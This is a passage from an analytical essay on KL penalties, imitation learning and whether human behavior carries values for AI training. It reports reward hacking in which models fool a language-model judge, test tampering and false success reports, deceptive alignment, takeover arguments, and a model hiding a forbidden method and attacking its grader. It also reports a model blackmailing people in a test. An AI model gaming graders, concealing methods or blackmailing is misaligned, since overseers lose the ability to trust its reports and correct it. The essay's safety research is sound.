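| *DAPO* | March 2025 | Long reasoning takes the model far from its start anyway |
| *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* | May 2025 | In a test, the penalty pulled the policy back and math scores stalled |
| *MiMo* | May 2025 | Better performance without loss of stability |
| *GLM-4.5* | August 2025 | None stated |
| *Olmo 3* | December 2025 | Freer updates, with no over-optimization or instability |
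| *GLM-5* | February 2026 | Faster improvement |
| *Tmax* | June 2026 | A small penalty made collapses milder but lowered reward |

These statements vary in scope. The GLM-4.5 developers say they left out the penalty when training on math, code and science. They don't say whether they used one in a later, general stage, which includes a reward model trained on human preferences. The table is therefore compatible with Lambert's finding that most training on human feedback still uses the penalty.

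Some recipes for training reasoning models kept the penalty toward the starting model. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, lists Light-R1 and Logic-RL, both with substantial improvements. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty and that a coefficient of only 0.0001 prevented this. Accounts of Kimi, a Chinese model family, differ. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, cites a 2025 Kimi report as keeping the penalty for stability, whereas Lambert finds none in the recipes from K2 to K3. The two accounts may describe different models.

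Hardly any of the stated reasons concern values. The developers wanted higher scores and stable training, and they judged the penalty by those standards.

### The result depends on how easily the reward can be fooled

Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models with no penalty, with a KL penalty, and with their own alternative, gradient regularization. The table shows the share of chat answers that a judge model chose over reference answers and the share of math test problems solved correctly.

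| Task and source of reward | Model size (parameters) | Start | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, learned reward model | 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Math, checked by rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Math, checked by rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Math, judged by a language model | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
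| Math, judged by a language model | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When a rule checked the answers, the penalty gave no benefit and lowered the smaller model's score by eight points. When a language model judged them instead, the larger model trained without the penalty almost stopped solving problems. Models in these runs added stray brackets and made-up HTML tags, which fooled the judge. This evidence supports the developers who dropped the penalty for rule-checked tasks, but the same choice would be risky with a reward that a model can exploit.

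Gradient regularization replaces the anchor with a preference for stable scores. The model maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R] - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\phi J \rVert^2$$

where $\tilde R$ is the proxy reward, $J$ is its average under the policy, $\phi$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The gradient measures how sharply the average score changes when the parameters change slightly. A trick that depends on an exact arrangement of brackets tends to sit on a narrow peak, and the extra term steers training away from such peaks.

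Favoring flat regions helps against errors in a reward, but probably not against omissions. The courier robot saves a minute by blocking the fire exit with its cart, regardless of the cart's exact position, so the high score covers a broad region. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favor a region that is flat but wrong.

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues changed the reward model instead. Their method repeatedly draws 64 answers, selects the one the reward model scores highest, and trains the reward model to score these selected answers lower relative to a reference policy's answers. The reward model must also keep predicting people's recorded choices. The next table shows the share of summaries that a judge model rated above human-written ones, along with the divergence from the reference policy.

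| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9 nats) | 7.2% (193 nats) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (12 nats) | 40.8% (114 nats) |

The pessimistic reward removed the need for a penalty, but its best result was barely above the ordinary model's. The method also still depends on the baseline, because the reward model learned its pessimism by comparison with the reference policy's answers. And a policy 114 nats from the reference policy may have lost qualities that the judging didn't cover.

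### Moving the baseline during training

One compromise keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the baseline with the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues tested these reference resets on summarization, again with a gold reward model as the judge. A one-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 62.2% under a fixed penalty to 78.1% with resets, and two of the other three models also improved. The fourth, which already won 82.5% of the time, fell by half a percentage point.

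Resetting the baseline after each stage of training weakens the protection. At the optimum, each stage multiplies the current baseline's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so $i$ stages multiply the original probabilities by $e^{ir/\beta}$, the same factor as a single stage with the penalty weight divided by $i$. With the strong anchor of $\beta$ = 1, the courier robot blocks the exit on 3% of its rounds after one stage. After five stages, it blocks the exit on 60%, the same as after one stage with the weak anchor of $\beta$ = 0.2.

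In the experiments, weakening a fixed penalty did not work as well as resets. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path of training, since each stage ran long enough for the model to settle in a flatter region where the reward model was more accurate. Their explanation concerns the quality of the reward, so it gives no reason to expect resets to preserve habits that the reward does not measure.

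### Some tests used a faulty penalty

The Skywork comparison is among the evidence that a penalty holds back reasoning. With a coefficient of 0.001, the divergence fell rapidly toward zero in the second stage of training and scores on a math competition stopped improving. However, the researchers added the penalty to the training loss in a form known as k3:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1$$

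Averaged over words drawn from $\pi$, this penalty equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. But training uses the gradient of each sampled term, which ignores how changing $\pi$ also changes which words are drawn. That gradient is $(1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)\nabla\ln\pi$, and its average over fresh samples from $\pi$ is $-\sum \pi_{\text{ref}}\nabla\ln\pi$, the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$.

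The faulty version puts the baseline first, so it gives only a small penalty for acts that the baseline never performs. It mainly pushes the model to keep doing everything the baseline does.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares several versions of the penalty in training a 7-billion-parameter model on math. The versions with correct gradients always outperformed the one that puts the k3 estimator in the loss. Some of the reported downside of the penalty may therefore come from how it was implemented.

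Even a correct penalty toward the starting model can have significant drawbacks. ODIN and Tmax both report this trade-off, and the earlier experiment with a model that exploited its grader also showed it.

### Qualities that nobody scored

The most relevant measurement comes from *APO* (2025), which trained a model that handles images and text on reasoning tasks, with and without the penalty. The model did better on those tasks without the penalty at most points in training, but it did consistently better with the penalty on general benchmarks that the training did not target. This is direct evidence that the penalty preserved general ability that the reward left out, but general ability is easier to measure than most of what people care about.

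*GUI-Libra* (2026) reports a related effect in agents that operate apps through the screen. The researchers scored agents on single recorded steps, then measured how often they completed whole tasks. The step score predicted task completion significantly better for models trained with the penalty. The correlation was 0.63 for models trained without it and 0.76 for all models together.

In the same experiment, removing the penalty sharply reduced the policy's entropy, meaning that it concentrated on fewer actions. Less variety isn't always a loss. Lake and colleagues re-examined reports that assistant training makes answers less diverse, and found that the drop occurred mostly because training removed unhelpful content and produced longer answers that combined several of the pretrained model's responses.

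The evidence on legible reasoning is indirect. The GLM-4.5 developers added a separate training stage to reduce language mixing, excessive repetition and formatting mistakes. These faults often affected less than 1% of outputs, so the developers collected prompts likely to trigger them. *Magistral* (2025), on the first reasoning model from the French company Mistral, describes a method for controlling which language the model reasons in. Neither account compares the rate of these faults with and without a KL penalty, so the penalty's absence may not have caused them.

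These remedies resemble state constraints because developers identified a specific fault and penalized it. A penalty for departing from readable text would also have discouraged faults that nobody had noticed.

The GLM-5 developers went partway back to an anchor. They observed that training on model-written answers led to verbose and formulaic text, and added answers by human experts as models of style. They also found that successive stages of training eroded earlier skills. To recover them, a final stage trained the model with the signal

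$$\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}}{\pi}$$

for each word, where the teachers are checkpoints saved after earlier stages. Averaged over the model's own words, this signal is the negative of the KL divergence from the teacher. So the developers removed the KL penalty to speed up reasoning training, and then minimized the same kind of divergence at the end. Their baseline at that point was a set of heavily trained models, and it could restore only what those models still had.

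None of the comparisons measured honesty about completed work. A KL penalty may not protect it well, because a false report can be fluent. Suppose a coding model fails to run its tests, and the baseline would falsely claim success in 5% of such cases. A policy that always makes the claim adds ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats, to the KL divergence. At a coefficient of 0.05, the fixed value that Lambert finds in one open training library, this reduces the reward by 0.15 units. If a convincing report earns 1 unit, the reward for lying exceeds the penalty. Two hundred words of nonsense, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the baseline, would add about 1,840 nats and reduce the reward by 92 units. The penalty is thus much stronger against faults that change nearly every word than against a false claim in a single sentence. Dropping it may therefore have harmed readability more than honesty,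 but this is an inference from arithmetic that nobody has tested.

### The starting point as an anchor

An explicit penalty may never have been the main protection. Reinforcement learning strengthens responses that the model already produces, so it cannot reward a response the model never tries. Lambert summarizes evidence for this view from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026). Among policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tended to find those closest to the starting model in KL divergence. That divergence also explained 96% of the variation in how much the model forgot of its earlier skills.

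When the reward is either 0 or 1, we can calculate exactly which always-successful policy is closest to the starting model. It draws only from the starting model's successful answers, in their original proportions. If the starting model succeeds with probability $p$, this policy's divergence from it is $\ln(1/p)$, which is 1.4 nats for a model that succeeds a quarter of the time. If half of the starting model's successful answers are clearly explained, half of the new policy's answers are too.

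This policy is a quantilizer with $q = p$, so its implicit anchor gives the least protection on problems the model rarely solves. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem honestly once in 1,000 attempts, passes by tampering with the tests once in 1,000, and otherwise fails. The policy nearest to the starting model that always passes will tamper half the time.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with a penalty coefficient of zero, the objective makes no reference to the starting model, which leaves room for catastrophic forgetting. All policies that always succeed score the same, however much they differ in other ways, so nothing in the objective requires training to end at the one closest to the starting model.

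Small updates can still add up to a large change from the starting model. Most current recipes limit each update relative to the policy that produced the latest batch of text. In GLM-5's, for example, training gains nothing from making a word more than 28% likelier in one update. But a response whose probability starts at 1% and grows by 28% with each update reaches 85% after 18 updates. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, divergence from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

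In practice, the outcome again depends on the reward. Lambert shows a run of an earlier Olmo model with no penalty. Over about a million attempts, the divergence rose and then fluctuated while the score kept climbing, which he regards as healthy. Magistral's developers report that training on text alone kept most of the starting model's capabilities. But the math model that fell to 1.9% under a language-model judge and the summarizer that drifted 193 nats were also trained without a penalty, and both started from the same models as the versions trained with one.

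## Whether human conduct carries values, flaws or both

Keeping a machine close to human behavior protects people only as far as that behavior is worth keeping. The couriers left the fire exit clear on 99 of every 100 rounds, but wedged the security door open on 60. Researchers and philosophers disagree about which habit is more typical of people, and about whether a machine that learned from people would keep their restraint.

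### Rules people follow but cannot state

Native speakers use their language well without knowing most of its rules. Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, uses this example in *Learning Normativity*, a research agenda on how machines might learn correct behavior. Children usually speak fluently before anyone teaches them grammar, and linguists are still trying to write down what speakers already do. The rules that people can state hold in most cases but never cover all of them. If consideration for others works like grammar, a record of how people behave contains much that a list of constraints leaves out.

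Some contributors to AI safety forums go further and argue that copying human actions is useful because people have already shaped those actions to promote what they value. A machine that copies the couriers can therefore promote those values without anyone having to describe them. Training on human ratings may carry over less of what people value, because it rewards whatever the raters approve of, including behavior that no person would have produced.

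People shape their actions around their own values and incentives. Couriers have a strong reason not to block a fire exit, because they could die in the same fire as the residents. They have less reason not to wedge the security door open, which saves them a minute but exposes the residents to burglaries. Conduct therefore probably reflects the values of the person acting better than those of the people affected.

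Written text may be less one-sided. *Alignment By Default?*, a 2026 essay from the Cosmos Institute, argues that a model can't predict human writing well without learning how people judge one another. For example, a promise binds the speaker, an accusation calls for an answer, and an excuse acknowledges a standard and asks for an exception. According to the essay, pretraining leaves a model with a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do, what counts as a reasonable answer, and how help differs from harm, and later training selects from it.

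In the security door example, a log of courier rounds records only that the door was open, while a message apologizing for it also shows that the door should have been closed. A model trained on such messages could learn this norm even though the couriers break it most of the time, but this leaves open whether it would act on the norm or the habit.

The essay cites a March 2026 comparison of pretrained models with versions given further training, using thousands of human decisions in strategic games. In games with many rounds, where people reward cooperation and punish betrayal, the pretrained models were the better predictors of human choices by a ratio of nearly 10 to 1. The further-trained models did better in single-round games, where people stay closer to the recommendations of game theory. This is evidence that pretraining captures how people treat each other over time, but not that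 what it captures is good, since correctly predicting revenge counts as much as correctly predicting forgiveness.

Cosmos Institute accepts this, saying that models inherit all of us and not just the best of us. It also considers the objection that simulating a norm differs from being bound by it, just as playing saints and villains equally well does not make an actor a saint. It replies that later training can select the saint only because the model already contains one. That is a reason to expect later training to work, but a much weaker reason to anchor to the pretrained model, which also contains the villain.

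### What a good imitator would never do

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend imitation learning against the claim that it could lead to human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people with such control would accept extinction. A machine that took over and then let humanity die out would therefore be easy to tell apart from a person. Training pushes an imitator toward being indistinguishable from people, so better training should make this outcome less likely.

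The argument is convincing for acts that nobody has ever done and almost nobody would accept. It does not cover wedging open security doors, because couriers do this and an excellent imitator would do it just as often.

Cohen also led the work, described earlier, showing that an optimizer can stay close to a model of people while behaving unlike any person. The two positions are compatible, because an imitator repeats the model's errors only as often as the model predicts them, while an optimizer makes errors more often when they increase its reward. In their conclusion, Cohen and Hutter similarly contrast imitators with agents trained to be as competent as possible over the long term. They consider those agents dangerous and want regulators to restrict them. An anchored policy lies between the two, and the weaker its anchor, the less the case for pure imitation supports it.

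### Whether copying people produces a planner

David Krueger, an AI researcher, raised a problem that would affect even a system trained only to imitate people. People plan, so a good imitator will probably contain some kind of planning process, but that process may differ from the human one. A person plans a limited distance ahead and stops when the result is good enough. Describing those limits takes extra information, so "achieve this goal" is often simpler than "achieve this goal the way a person would." If training favors simple explanations, the imitator might learn to plan without the limits, and it might then seize resources to make sure it succeeds.

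In *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online discussion of a proposal to run many fast imitations of people, Cohen argued that the data would rule out the hypothesis that people are powerful, unlimited planners. Whatever goal people are assumed to have, this hypothesis predicts that they will do things like take over the world. They don't, so a predictor that compares hypotheses would drop every version of it almost immediately.

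Krueger called this a very good argument but doubted that it applied to neural networks. He pictured a network learning through sudden general insights and refining them afterwards. It might first learn that people plan, and only later learn about their shortcuts and restrictions. During the dangerous period in between, the network would plan without human limits.

Cohen and Hutter later argued that Krueger's worry relies on two incompatible assumptions about the planner's competence. To fit the data, the planner has to resemble a person doing ordinary careful work, such as agonizing over the wording of a paper, but to be dangerous it has to take over the world just to be sure of success. They also doubted that a model would learn human planning in most situations and unlimited planning in a few, because that would be a cumbersome way to explain all the data. And if a small change to the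 network would make it match human behavior better, training is likely to make that change.

This is a good reason to expect long training to produce the right result. It is a weaker reason for confidence about behavior during training, though an imitator that nobody uses until training is finished has little opportunity to act on a half-learned plan. The reply is also strongest against extreme planners. If couriers plan a day ahead, a robot that plans a week ahead would behave like them on most rounds, so the record might not reveal the difference. Cohen thought, in the discussion, that roughly human planning toward slightly wrong goals would not be catastrophic. That seems right if catastrophe means extinction, but a slightly wrong goal is enough to lose an unstated value.

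Demski described a related risk in a comment on esweet's post *Curiosity about Aligning Values* (2021). A network that imitates people would develop its own preferences, which would have to match human ones in typical cases but could differ greatly in extreme ones. The network's presence could itself push the world into extreme cases.

A more elaborate worry draws on 2019 work by Evan Hubinger and others on what they call deceptive alignment. Applied to imitation, the worry is that a planner hidden inside the network behaves well during training to avoid being altered, then pursues its own goal once people start using the system. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a network must also contain a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the planner would only approve that part's output every time, which requires no planning. Training should therefore replace the planner with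 something simpler or put its parameters to better use. They admit that this reply depends on the network's design, since the two parts might share parameters, and they put more trust in arguments that don't depend on it.

### From what people do to what they should do

In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) object to imitation on philosophical grounds. They use "naturalistic fallacy", a term the philosopher G. E. Moore introduced in 1903, for the mistake of inferring what ought to happen from premises that only describe what does happen. Their example is the inference from "Few people tell the truth" to "Not telling the truth is ethical." Even if the conclusion were true, the premise would not support it.

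Adding the premise that machines ought to have our values makes the inference valid, but Kim, Donaldson and Hooker think this premise is self-defeating, because most people cheat a little and people do not want to have all the values they observe in others. They distinguish a mimetic machine, which is as honest as the average person, from an anchored one, which is honest in every case apart from the exceptions that moral philosophers recognize. They recommend the anchored approach, which ties behavior to values such as honesty, fairness and health. Their use of "anchored" is nearly the opposite of the sense in "behavior anchor", which ties a policy to what people do.

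The unstated value judgment usually lies in the choice of whose behavior to copy. For example, an experimental robot wheelchair learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians who did the same. On a crowded New York sidewalk, it might have learned to jostle. The wheelchair was polite because the researchers chose polite people for it to copy.

The same is true of the theorems about quantilizers. A designer who assumes that the couriers' record is k-adequate commits no fallacy, because hidden loss depends on what people care about, which makes the assumption a premise about value. But the designer must still defend that premise for these couriers, in this building, under the pay scheme they worked with. The objection refutes the view that human behavior is correct by definition, but leaves open whether it is a good source of evidence.

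Evidence from human writing has its own defects. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker review research showing that people seldom knowingly do what they believe is immoral, and instead describe what they did in a way that makes it acceptable. People also judge the same act more harshly when it turns out badly and tend to forget details of their own cheating. A courier's message about the security door might therefore be a sincere explanation of why leaving it open was fine.

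Their preferred approach is also limited because someone has to name the values. They try to reduce this dependence with a general test. Suppose someone steals a watch from a shop because they want it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons did the same, the shop would install better security and nobody would get away with it. The theft fails the test because the thief's reasons can't hold for everyone at once. Wedging the security door open also fails if the courier's reason is that one open door won't matter while everybody else keeps theirs shut. But applying the test requires knowing the courier's reasons, and a record of rounds contains only actions. It also requires a factual judgment about what would happen if everyone acted the same way, and the paper accepts that observing people can help with that judgment.

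### Conduct as imperfect evidence

Demski makes a milder objection. Human behavior contains a lot of information about norms, but a machine that learns to predict behavior has not yet learned the norms. A child who reads a misspelled word may learn to treat it as a mistake, whereas a model trained only to predict text learns how often people make it. People are also better at recognizing correct usage than at producing it, which is why they can edit their own writing. Similarly, a courier who props the door open on most rounds might immediately say, if asked, that it should be shut.

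Asking people doesn't settle the matter either, since *Learning Normativity* treats every source as fallible. Demonstrations contain errors, teachers make mistakes, and stated rules have exceptions. Demski suggests that imitation might get 99% of the way to good judgment and leaves open whether that is enough for safety. His first sketch of a solution is a quantilizer that also learns its own baseline, scoring rule and cutoff, so that people's feedback can correct any of them. Human behavior would remain one source of evidence but would no longer be the standard. This proposal goes further than the methods for repairing a reward described earlier, but it has not been tested in experiments.

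In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant point out a drawback of having AI systems learn from people at all. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transit network and human experts review the plan. If the system knows a lot about transit and nothing about people, a plan that looks good to the experts is probably good. If it has also learned what people approve of, the plan may look good because the system has learned how to please reviewers. They compare this to a student who prepares by studying past tests, which makes the score a weaker measure of how well the student knows the subject. The same knowledge that lets a baseline carry unstated values therefore makes the system's mistakes harder for people to catch. They concede that doing without this knowledge is difficult, because explicit specifications usually leave out things people care about.

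### People in situations nobody has been in

Wei Dai, who has written extensively about AI safety, doubts that people behave safely in extreme or unusual circumstances. If they don't, an accurate copy won't either. This is a practical concern for the proposal in *Just Imitate Humans?*, which would record groups of people working at a computer, learn to imitate them, and run very many copies at high speed. The discussion also covers whether a copy might panic on realizing that it is a copy, as a person might, and whether a copy that manages thousands of others might develop ambitions it never had as an ordinary employee.

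Cohen's answer has two parts. He thinks that well-adjusted people would not kill everyone, however strange their situation became. He also proposes that the system hand over to the real people whenever it expects to learn much from their choice. More precisely, it acts alone only if the expected change in its beliefs, measured as a KL divergence, is at most $\varepsilon$. If $w$ is the weight it currently gives to the correct description of the people, then

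$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{people} \,\|\, \text{imitator}) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{w}$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 0.001 nats and $w$ = 0.1, the divergence is at most 0.01 nats. Because the human distribution is the first argument of the divergence, the second distribution can still give a 1% probability to something people would never do. That is probably tolerable in an imitator, but an optimizer could exploit it.

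Handing over to a person also solves a different problem from the one Wei Dai raised. It helps when the machine doesn't know what people would do in a flooded lobby, but if the couriers themselves would panic and wedge every fire door open, calling one of them leads to the same result. Cohen accepts this and says the right question is what the real people would do once called.

### Whether human restraint survives further learning

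The 2026 essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, set off a debate about what would happen to human-like restraint in a system that kept learning long after it stopped learning from people. Byrnes is mainly concerned with future systems that learn as brains do, by a form of reinforcement learning, and he considers language models very different from them. Commenters pressed him on why a system built from imitations of people wouldn't keep human goals as it grew more capable.

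Byrnes replied by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, to see whether they would invent new sciences, as people have since 30,000 BC. To make progress, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would pile up. He concluded that they would have to judge ideas by their results, and that this judging would gradually supply nearly all of their training and dilute away the niceness they got from human text.

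If each century in the box added as much training material as people had originally supplied, the human share would fall to 9% after ten centuries. That small share could still have a large influence, because the original habits also affect what gets learned next. One commenter made this point about people, who invented the sciences while keeping their social instincts. Another observed that people usually choose projects that fit their values, and often notice when success at a project starts to conflict with those values.

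A third participant expected long periods of reinforcement learning to put pressure on a model's character, but thought it more than 50% likely that training for good character before and during that learning would outweigh that pressure. This participant was somewhat less confident about superintelligent systems. Byrnes answered that people who expect this rarely explain where the training signal for open-ended learning would come from.

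Neither side offered measurements, so the disagreement depends on what selects new behavior. If only results select it, nothing in the process favors restraint, and Byrnes is probably right about where it leads. Restraint could survive if something shaped by human values keeps influencing the selection. A fixed anchor to the original model would be one such influence, and repeated training could not dilute it unless someone replaced the baseline. The anchor would also make the new sciences harder to reach, because a model trained before their invention assigns very little probability to their ideas. Byrnes doubts that language models can learn in this open-ended way at all, but his argument about dilution applies to any system that can.

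### Copied faults and how to measure them

To show that a machine copied a human fault, one would want to know how often people commit it, how often the machine does, and whether a simple rule would have stopped it. The best-known cases lack the first two figures. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from messages on Twitter, began posting racist and misogynistic replies, and went offline. Amazon spent four years on a tool for screening job applicants and abandoned it in 2018, after finding that data mostly about men had biased its predictions toward them. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker discuss both cases but give no rate for the people or the system. The cases show that machines pick up human faults, but not whether the machines are better or worse than the people they learned from.

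Named constraints could have prevented part of each problem. A list of banned words would have stopped some of Tay's posts but missed abuse in polite language. Hiding applicants' sex from the hiring tool might not have been enough, because other details in a résumé can reveal it. A limit on the difference between selection rates for men and women would have addressed the bias directly, if somebody had thought to measure that difference.

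In the driving experiment by Cornelisse and Vinitsky, described earlier, more than 12% of replayed human drives left the road, compared with 2% to 4% for the anchored policies. The human rate is probably too high. An explicit rule reduced the policies' reward for leaving the road, so the result gives no reason to expect a similar improvement for faults that increase reward.

At Pennsylvania's constitutional convention of 1837, delegates voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker cite this against a proposal to settle moral dilemmas for self-driving cars by adding up people's preferences. The human rate of this fault was 63%. A system that answered like a randomly chosen delegate would have had the same rate, and one that adopted the winning option would have denied the vote every time. A constraint guaranteeing equal voting rights would have prevented both results,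 but if the delegates had written the constraints, most would have voted against including it.

Recent language models show behavior that looks like human misconduct, though its origin is less certain. According to a Cosmos Institute essay, Anthropic's report on its Mythos model describes the model attacking a program that had rejected its work. In rare cases, the model found an answer by a forbidden method and then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection. The essay interprets this as the corner-cutting of a person under pressure. That is plausible, but reinforcement learning could teach the same behavior to a system trained on no text about people.

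A separate Anthropic experiment is better evidence that some of this behavior is inherited. Researchers found internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions and traced them largely to pretraining. Strengthening the desperation pattern made the model blackmail people more often in a test. This links a harmful act to something learned from human text, but without a human rate for comparison, the experiment can't show whether the model is more prone to blackmail than a desperate person.

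Designers could stop a model from attacking its grader by denying it access to the grading program. The concealed shortcut is harder to rule out. The model's final solution uses only permitted steps, so constraining that solution does not prevent the shortcut.

### Which faults an anchor keeps

How much an anchor can do about a fault depends on how common the fault is, how many machines copy it, and whether people ever had a chance to show that they cared.

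| Kind of fault or gap | Courier example | With an anchor | With a named constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common among people | Security door wedged open | Stays, and grows if it pays | Works if someone sees it as a fault |
| Rare among people | Fire exit blocked | Stays rare unless optimization favors it | Works if someone thinks of it |
| Harmless until many do it | Cart left by the mailboxes | Stays at the human rate in each robot | Can limit the total |
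| Value never put to the test | Recording residents' conversations | Depends on how the baseline treats new acts | Works if someone thinks of it |

Common faults are the easiest for designers to discover, because any week of the couriers' record contains dozens of open doors, so constraints work well for them. The exception is a fault so widespread that nobody regards it as one, as with the majority in Pennsylvania. The baseline and the list of constraints then both fail, because they come from the same people.

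Rare faults, such as the small amount of cheating that most people do, are harder to find by inspection. An anchor holds them near their human rate until they raise the proxy reward enough, and then optimization multiplies them, as the earlier theorems describe. Designers therefore gain most by looking for rare acts that would raise that reward, even ones they have never seen a courier commit.

Human behavior that causes little trouble in one person can become a problem when many machines copy it exactly. Suppose a courier leaves a cart in front of the mailboxes for one minute in every 30, and residents barely notice. If the company replaces the courier with 20 robots that do the same thing at unrelated times, at least one cart is in the way about half the time. Each robot's divergence from the courier is zero, so even the strictest anchor to human behavior would change nothing. A limit of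 one cart by the mailboxes solves the problem because it applies to the lobby and not to any single robot. The proposal to run great numbers of fast human imitations would multiply ordinary habits in the same way. The test that Kim, Donaldson and Hooker apply to the watch thief, "what if everyone did this?", becomes a practical question once every machine runs the same policy.

Some values never appear in the record because people had no occasion to act on them, as with the vase that Alice never walked past. The couriers carried no recording equipment, so their rounds contain no evidence about whether residents mind a robot storing what it hears through their doors. If the baseline gives zero probability to anything the couriers never did, an anchor forbids the robot from recording residents and also from using its smoke sensor to call the fire department. A learned baseline can allow the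 call and discourage the recording only by guessing.

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that such guesses can be well founded. People care about much more than their actions can show, so a machine has to predict the rest from a limited sample. He holds that human values have a rational structure in which some give rise to others, and that a machine can therefore infer values from other values as well as from behavior. Residents who close their curtains and lower their voices in the hallway probably value privacy, and someone who values privacy would probably object to the recordings. How far this can go depends on how closely human values are connected. The same question decided whether Marklund and colleagues' estimate of a safe objective came to millions of bits or a handful.
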